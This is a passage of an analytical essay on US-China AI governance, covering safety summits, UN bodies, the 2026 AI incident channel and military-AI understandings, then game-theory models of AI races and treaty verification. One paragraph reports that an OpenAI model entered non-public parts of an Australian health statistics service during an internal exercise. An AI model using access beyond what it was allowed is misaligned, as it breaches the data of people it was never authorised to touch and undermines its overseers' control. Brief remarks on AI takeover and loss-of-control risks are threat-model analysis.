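The most specific promises in Seoul came from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, define the risks they considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its own conditional commitment to pause fits poorly with the last promise, but the governments that had welcomed that promise couldn't enforce it.

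The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across Europe and told the summit that "global leadership is still up for grabs". About sixty countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement covered access to the technology, jobs and energy use, but had little on catastrophic risks.

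The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement. JD Vance warned against excessive regulation there and said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also cautioned other governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states, plainly meaning China. In Britain, Sunak's successors objected for almost the opposite reason, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The two refusals are therefore not both evidence that the race had ended interest in safety. Still, within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute.

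India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. They supported wider access to AI, training for workers, and secure and trustworthy systems. Investment again attracted much of the attention, with the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each promising to spend $100 billion or more over several years. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still endorse the declaration because everything in it was voluntary.

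| Summit | Main result | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Recognition of catastrophic risks, and a shared scientific report | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Work on risk thresholds, and companies' promises to publish safety frameworks | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | General aims on access, jobs and energy | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
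| New Delhi, 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The arms race framing was only one reason for the move from safety to investment. Each host also chose an agenda that suited it. France wanted money for its AI industry, and India wanted poorer countries to get access to a technology that a few rich companies controlled. Many of those countries had never been very interested in discussing only the dangers of models they couldn't build. But von der Leyen and Vance both talked about AI leadership as something to win, and a government that thinks this way will naturally use a summit to announce data centres.

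### The United Nations

At the UN, the United States and China at first supported each other's nonbinding resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with American support.

In September 2024, the UN's members agreed to create two permanent bodies, and in August 2025 they settled the details. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies and researchers, and the General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies' mandates exclude military AI, the part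 of the field that most resembles an arms race.

The United States no longer supported the panel by February 2026, when the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This objection was to the UN rather than to China, and the second Trump administration has opposed many international bodies that have nothing to do with AI. But its opposition to such bodies overlaps with its rivalry with China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international organisations promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to influence those organisations' standards for surveillance technology.

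China has taken the opposite position. In September 2026 a journalist asked its foreign ministry whether talks between China and the United States were a sufficient basis for governing AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the talks but said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position, because most UN members are developing countries that it hopes to win over, and the new UN bodies can't force it to do anything.

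### Rival offers to the rest of the world

Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a day after the United States tightened its export controls on chips. He called for AI to remain under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it, whatever its size or political system. He also opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back.

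In July 2025, China followed this with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days after Trump's. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The Chinese plan covers safety testing and shared standards, but also computing infrastructure, open-source models and training for developing countries.

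Trump's plan treats other countries mainly as customers and allies. It calls for the government to help American companies export complete packages of chips, models, software and applications, because countries that can't get American technology may buy from a rival instead. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an executive order setting up an export programme. This approach follows from David Sacks's definition of winning, in which the world runs on American technology.

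The United States and China each propose rules that would restrict the other more than themselves. China's proposed norm against exclusive groups and technological monopolies would stop the United States from organising chip controls but would hardly affect China. The American approach would leave other countries dependent on suppliers that Washington can regulate. China's more cooperative rhetoric is not good evidence that it is less competitive, since a country that needs foreign chips has an interest in open trade.

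The competition for partners continued in November 2026. On 15 November the United States and nine other countries announced the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American initiative called Pax Silica that aims to protect AI supply chains. The other signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

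The signatories define what needs protecting very broadly. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, reports that the definition extends from software and raw materials to ports, power systems and digital platforms. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign too, although some EU members feared that such broad terms could limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy. The declaration sets up five working groups but has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China.

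China's foreign ministry replied the next day that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, which is almost exactly what Xi had said in 2023. India signed the American declaration nine months after hosting a summit whose text China endorsed, so countries can evidently accept offers from both sides.

### The first talks between Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul AI summit. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

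The two presidents did reach one agreement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. This narrow commitment does not prevent AI from analysing radar data or recommending a response to a president who has a few minutes to decide. Neither side can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

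But the history of this commitment suggests that talk of a race does not make agreement impossible. The National Security Commission on AI recommended it in the same 2021 report that called for winning the competition with China. The United States, Britain and France made it in 2022 without waiting for China or Russia. China agreed two years later, while the United States was repeatedly tightening its chip controls. It probably helped that neither country wanted to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war.

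### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they signed nothing.

Preparations for their second meeting went further. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal for each country to notify the other about AI incidents that threaten national security. The negotiators pursued it despite American accusations that China was stealing AI technology. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said this round of trade talks included the two countries' first AI dialogue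 under their economic and trade mechanism. Some later commentary called this the two governments' first dialogue on AI, overlooking their earlier talks in Geneva.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a permanent dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China published a matching list of eight outcomes, which includes the AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though the list does not connect this to AI.

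*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both versions of the AI clause, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's new term for AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it shows how easily two governments can publish different accounts of the same meeting, which matters more when they disagree about what they promised.

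Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what either government should do after receiving a warning. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

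OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the accident had involved a Chinese government system instead, officials in Beijing might well have suspected American spies. A quick call from Washington could have helped if OpenAI had noticed in time and the Chinese had believed the explanation. In *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), an opinion article for Yicai Global, Zhang Yue asks how the two countries would decide whether such an incident came from a malfunction, a criminal or a state. The two countries have not published an answer.

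Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover more than incidents, and he expected it to include human authority over consequential decisions and checks on advanced systems before their release. Neither subject is in China's public summary.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The third meeting took place on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and lasted about an hour. Ng (2026) explains in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it came at a tense moment, with new American chip restrictions and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy.

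Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's official account had one line on the subject, which said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, prevent security risks, and keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

Bessent made a more specific claim on television the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, shows that he described the agreement in several ways that don't mean the same thing. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

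The first version would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets. The third would let a general approve an operation and then leave thousands of such drones to fight it. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement, so no text shows which version Xi accepted, or whether he thought he had accepted any. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. On the day of Bessent's interview, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which fits the third version better than the first.

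Thorbecke, a columnist at Bloomberg, calls the military understanding "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation", which fairly describes its weakest version. The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons was narrower but firmer, because both governments wrote it down in the same terms.

It is also unclear whether the two governments held the session of the new dialogue that they had promised for November, or the conversation in Shenzhen took its place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the military understanding in writing.

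### Did rivalry empty these agreements?

One reading of this history is that competition between the United States and China left the agreements with little substance, and there is good evidence for part of this reading. China was absent from the testing agreement at Bletchley and did not sign in Seoul. The United States did not sign in Paris, where its vice president spoke of winning. The UN bodies do not cover military AI. No government has agreed with a rival to limit the size of its models, the speed of its research or the number of its chips, which are what a race is about.

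But most of these texts were weak from the start. The governments at Bletchley made no binding commitments, even though the United States and China were both still taking part. If rivalry were the main reason these texts lack substance, countries that trust each other should have agreed on much more among themselves.

Allies have agreed on only a little more than rivals have. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it. It is legally binding, but it exempts national defence, lets governments leave out national security work, and gives them a lot of freedom in how they apply it to private companies. The San Francisco Declaration, which American partners signed partly because of China, contains no binding controls. Governments seem reluctant to accept binding limits on AI, whoever the other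 parties are. They don't know what the technology will be able to do in two years, and many of them hope to make money from it.

Rivalry explains which partners governments choose and which subjects their AI agreements leave out better than it explains why so little in the agreements is binding. The exemptions for defence are the clearest example of such an omission, since defence is where a government most fears giving an advantage to an enemy.

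### Or did fear bring the rivals together?

The other reading is that Washington and Beijing started talking because they feared where an uncontrolled race would lead. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote before the September summit that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda (*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). The timing fits this reading, since employees of the leading companies had warned over the summer that AI might soon automate AI research, and Amodei published his call to slow down in September.

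There were signs of the same concern in China. Thorbecke reports that the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, explicitly includes the risk of losing control of AI. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation. Chinese companies have also begun to publish more about safety, though from a low base. In one analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. These developments weaken the argument, often made by American opponents of regulation, that China would never slow down, although companies can publish safety reports without slowing down.

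Another explanation for the September agreement is that both leaders wanted something to announce. Trade officials negotiated the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts, and it didn't require either country to give up any chips or models. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to begin with something relatively easy, like farm trade, and that AI was much harder. But a dialogue is an easy step even on a subject as hard as AI, so his point doesn't rule out this explanation.

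Fear has also led to agreements only on particular dangers of a race. The incident channel deals with accidents and misunderstandings, and the Lima and Shenzhen commitments deal with machines making decisions about war. These dangers are real, but none of the measures would slow the race, and Bessent was careful to keep the subjects separate. In the interview where he described the military understanding, he said that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That week his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

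Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026) argues that American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance feed each other, as in a security dilemma, and that race language makes this worse. Paraná recommends regular dialogue as a remedy. Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine, and it suits China to start the cycle with American restrictions. An American official would start with China's 2017 plan or its use of AI for surveillance, but the cycle works the same way from either starting point.

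The two readings are compatible, since fear better explains why the governments talk at all and rivalry better explains what they leave out. They have agreed to measures that would make their competition less likely to end in an accidental war, much as the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 while still building missiles.

The effects of the framing are hard to separate from those of the rivalry it describes. Vance's speech in Paris is probably the best example of using race language against an international ethics initiative, but his administration also disliked the UN and European regulation for other reasons. But officials who constantly talk about beating China negotiated the incident channel, and Trump, who has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, announced it as an achievement. The framing has evidently not prevented agreements that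 help both sides avoid a disaster. An agreement to slow AI development somewhat would be a much harder test, and neither government has publicly proposed one to the other.

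## Does racing make AI less safe, and can rivals agree to stop?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed slowing AI development together. Whether they should depends on how much danger racing adds and whether each could be confident that the other was holding back. Researchers have studied both questions with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one side's best choice depends on what the other does. The numbers in their models are mostly guesses, so the models can't predict what governments will do, but they can help show which beliefs make racing reasonable.

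### A model of a race

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that a journal published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that cuts its safety from 0.9 to 0.6 gains 0.3 on its rivals but raises the chance of disaster if it wins from 10% to 40%.

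Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. An American official who believes that losing to China would mean permanent domination has an enmity close to 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can let the leader win, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − lead, which is worth just under *s* − lead to it. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once *s* − lead is no more than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead / *e*. If the leader is more careful than this, the second team undercuts it and the leader cuts its own safety in reply, until they reach that level. The leader's safety is therefore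 the smaller of 1 and lead / *e*, which matches the paper's formula.

Here is what happens with a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's payoff if it lets the leader win | Most it could get by overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the same lead and technology in every row, changing only how the teams feel about each other takes the chance of disaster from 80% to zero.

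A small lead is dangerous for the same reason as high enmity. At *e* = 1, halving the lead to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster to 90%. An article in Lawfare, written after DeepSeek's success made the contest look closer, concludes that "the closer the game, the more sense it makes to declare a truce". But a reader of the model could also conclude, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued, that the United States should extend its lead so that it can be careful without falling behind.

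Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more. For two teams with *e* = 1 and capability ranging from 0 to 2, twice the range of safety, the paper's formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that doesn't know any team's capability has little reason to skimp on safety, because the contest probably isn't close enough for that to change who wins. But a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take more risk to stay ahead. AI companies are closer to the second situation, since they release their models and outsiders quickly rank them.

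More teams usually mean more danger. With five teams instead of two, the three risks rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than caution, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. The benefit is small. At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk only where it was already about 5% or less.

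These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's enmity or safety on these scales. In the model, a disaster is never worse than the success of a hated rival, which makes the teams more reckless than people who think AI might kill everyone. But the model's teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, while real teams may underestimate it.

### Could speed also help safety?

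The model assumes that making AI safer slows its development, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim. The best argument against this assumption is that safety research needs powerful AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. Researchers learn how to control advanced systems partly by studying them, and AI may do much of the safety research itself. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research.

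Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that safety depends on how much safety research people finish before each new level of capability arrives. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. A race also gives companies a reason to assign their staff and AI systems to making models more capable. And testing a model for dangerous abilities does little good if competition keeps the company from stopping when it finds them.

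The halving is too simple, because it assumes that safety researchers don't speed up as well. If AI systems do the safety research and become twice as fast, the loss could be much smaller. The argument is stronger for politics, because a legislature doesn't pass laws twice as quickly when models improve twice as quickly. Of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider, AI that reliably does what its developers intend would by itself rule out only one, a takeover by AI with goals of its own. Someone could still misuse the AI to seize power, a country could start a preventive war, social systems could break down in a cascade, or control could pass gradually to machines without anyone deciding that it should.

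A race could also cause a war long before superintelligence exists. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they were ahead and fight because both expected to win. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's collection, thinks faster development of AGI could make the nuclear balance more stable. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might reduce misunderstandings and help monitor arms control, though a country would have to get through the dangerous period first.

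### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Even if racing is dangerous, a country might still be right to race. That depends on how it ranks four outcomes. Suppose it values them like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This game is a stag hunt, which some researchers call a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will turn up goes after a rabbit. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think global competition in AI is more like a stag hunt than a race. In their view, the reward for cooperating is partly that it avoids mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

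Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*. Racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is at least as good as racing if *q* is one half or more. A government that puts the chance at 60% should hold back, since that gives it 2.8 instead of 2.6. A government with the same preferences that puts the chance at 40% should race, since that gives it 2.4 instead of 2.2.

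If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*q*, which is always 1 more than holding back. Even a government that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, so an agreement would need penalties as well as trust. A penalty worth 2 for racing alone would return its value to 3 and make the game a stag hunt again.

The arms race framing could affect either number. Someone who hears that China will race whatever happens may lower their estimate of *q*. Someone who hears that the winner takes everything may raise the value they put on racing alone. Rendall and colleagues quote a version of the second claim from Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Pessimism about the rival is enough to start a race in a stag hunt, but only a change in the payoffs can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. (Whether such talk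 actually changes what officials believe is a separate question.)

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), works out the boundary between the two games. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one gets AGI first. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

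The gain from accelerating is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), the improvement in a country's chance of coming first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If *c* is 1, both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had. If *c* is 4, mutual restraint can last.

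Under these payoffs, a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will too is at least the gain from racing divided by the loss from a catastrophe. With a gain of 2, that threshold is one half if the loss is 4 and one in ten if the loss is 20. A country that expects a worse catastrophe therefore needs less trust in its rival, as long as it believes its own restraint could help prevent one.

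That last condition matters because Abraham and colleagues assume that one racing country creates as much danger as two, so in their model a country should always race if its rival does. They acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. If it added enough, holding back could make sense even when the rival races.

### Would a rational state want to race?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of people who want to race to superintelligence, but argue that these premises are a reason not to race. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival.

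Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, think a rival might attack a superintelligence project before it finished. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese competitor to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might think it was about to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

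The same premises make losing control of the AI more dangerous, because the system could defeat the world's armies. They also imply that people would have little time to develop ways of controlling it, since a lead is likely to become decisive only if progress is extremely fast. If an American project to protect democracy from China did keep control of its AI, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its rivals, and could use it to end democracy in the United States.

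Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits their description only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, and even poor verification could provide that much confidence.

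But another of Katzke and Futerman's examples requires far more confidence that the rival will hold back. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it goes ahead. To prefer restraint, it would need to be more than 90% confident that China would hold back, compared with 11% in the other illustration. Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that the example leaves out the risks of war and of a coup. Still, the confidence a country needs varies enormously with numbers that nobody knows.

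Their conclusion also depends heavily on their premise about survival. A government that mainly wants to be safe would prefer a world without superintelligence to gambling on building it. A government that wants to dominate might prefer to win alone, which could make the game a prisoner's dilemma after all.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion, although the payoffs they use to illustrate it don't quite support them. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind:

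| | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Both race | Restraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What advocates of racing assume | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After allowing that the winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last row, but it still never does worse than restraint. The two tie at 3 if the rival holds back, and racing wins by 1 to 0 if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but that order is what gives racing its advantage. A small change would fix this. They also argue that cooperation would bring benefits of its own, and any bonus for mutual restraint would make the game a stag hunt.

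Their best argument is that the table leaves out how one country's choice affects the other's. If the United States races, China has more reason to think it must race too. A government that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed could start a race that would not have happened otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless, but they think no real opponent is like that.

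### How bad does a catastrophe have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each country's interests. In their model, a leading country and a trailing one each choose to race or to pause. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. Unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, they allow catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

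Depending on the payoffs and the size of the lead, they find four possible situations:

- In "Safe Harmony", both countries pause.
- In "Preemption", both race, each mainly because it fears the other will get there first.
- In "Trust", either outcome is stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses out of fear of a catastrophe, and the trailing country races because it sees a chance to overtake.

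Suppose winning safely is worth 1 and losing to the rival is worth 0. If the countries are level and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is worth about −1.6 or worse. That condition is fairly easy to meet for anyone who takes extinction seriously. But a country would pause while its rival raced only if a catastrophe were worth nearly −9 or worse. Between these values, each country should pause if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise race.

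An unequal contest makes agreement harder. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The trailing country won't join a pause unless it values a catastrophe at about −3.6 or worse, because pausing means almost certain defeat. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, similarly argues that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A bigger lead gives the trailing country less reason to stop, even though in the older model it lets the leader be more careful.

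How much this matters depends on the kind of agreement. The pause in Roussel and colleagues is temporary, and someone still eventually wins, but more safely. Under a lasting ban on superintelligence, nobody would finish that race, so the trailing country would not lose it. It might still object to staying behind in existing AI.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's safety order, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. Donald Trump has since revoked the order, and both Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Public concern has held up better. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI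 was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. But in the model, only governments' payoffs matter.

Fear of a catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a government slow down, either. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are spending faster on AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, when standard investment theory predicts that people will wait before making a very uncertain investment. He explains this with a preemption game, in which waiting could let the rival move first.

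In November 2026, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) called mutual restraint on frontier AI "the rational choice for each state". But in a stag hunt, the rational choice is to race if a state isn't confident enough that the other will show restraint. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) is more careful, saying that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

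The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, the moratorium paper and the paper by Rendall and colleagues. Two of the moratorium paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

### Can each side check on the other?

Wagman thinks a pact could work without trust if the two countries agreed on warning signs and on brakes they could enforce. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier AI, and that others can verify and independently audit those limits.

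Verification doesn't have to be perfect in a stag hunt. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is secretly racing, and that an inspection would catch a racing rival 80% of the time and never accuse an innocent one. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the rival is holding back rises to 83%. That is enough if the country needs 50% confidence to hold back too, but not if it needs 90%. A second clean inspection would raise the chance to 96%, but only if the rival couldn't fool both inspections with the same trick.

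The history of arms control suggests that small differences over inspections can matter a lot. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but disagreed over how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but both continued testing underground.

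Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why such disputes are common. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promise without exposing its military secrets. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, since the same model can write advertising copy or plan an attack. Katzke and Futerman therefore don't expect a treaty on all AI to work.

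They are more optimistic about a treaty on superintelligence. A project to build it would need huge data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence. A country could also protect its secrets by keeping the computers that train superintelligence separate from those that run its military AI.

Their claim that such a project would stand out from ordinary AI development looks weaker now than in 2024. The companies that hope to build superintelligence are trying to do so by improving the models they sell. An inspector who finds a data centre full of AI chips still has to determine whether the company is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

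Better algorithms are an even bigger problem, because they reduce the computing power that a project needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that progress beyond today's frontier will eventually not require large data centres, partly because developers will be able to spread training across many sites. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would make control harder. An agreement based on counting chips might therefore need stricter limits every year to have the same effect. A researcher with a better algorithm is harder to detect than a giant data centre, just as underground nuclear tests were harder to detect than atmospheric ones in 1963.

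Inspections could also backfire. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capabilities makes teams less careful. If inspectors found that the two sides were nearly equal, that finding could start the rush the treaty was supposed to prevent. Ideally, inspectors would learn only whether a country had broken the limits, but it is hard to check that without also learning what else the country can do.

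Researchers disagree about how much enforcement an agreement would need. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of a race might be enough to keep both sides compliant, since neither would gain by cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps respond even to small violations. The second view seems safer, because monitoring alone would not stop a rival from cheating if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, or if one government believes it is.

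### Who would be making the agreement?

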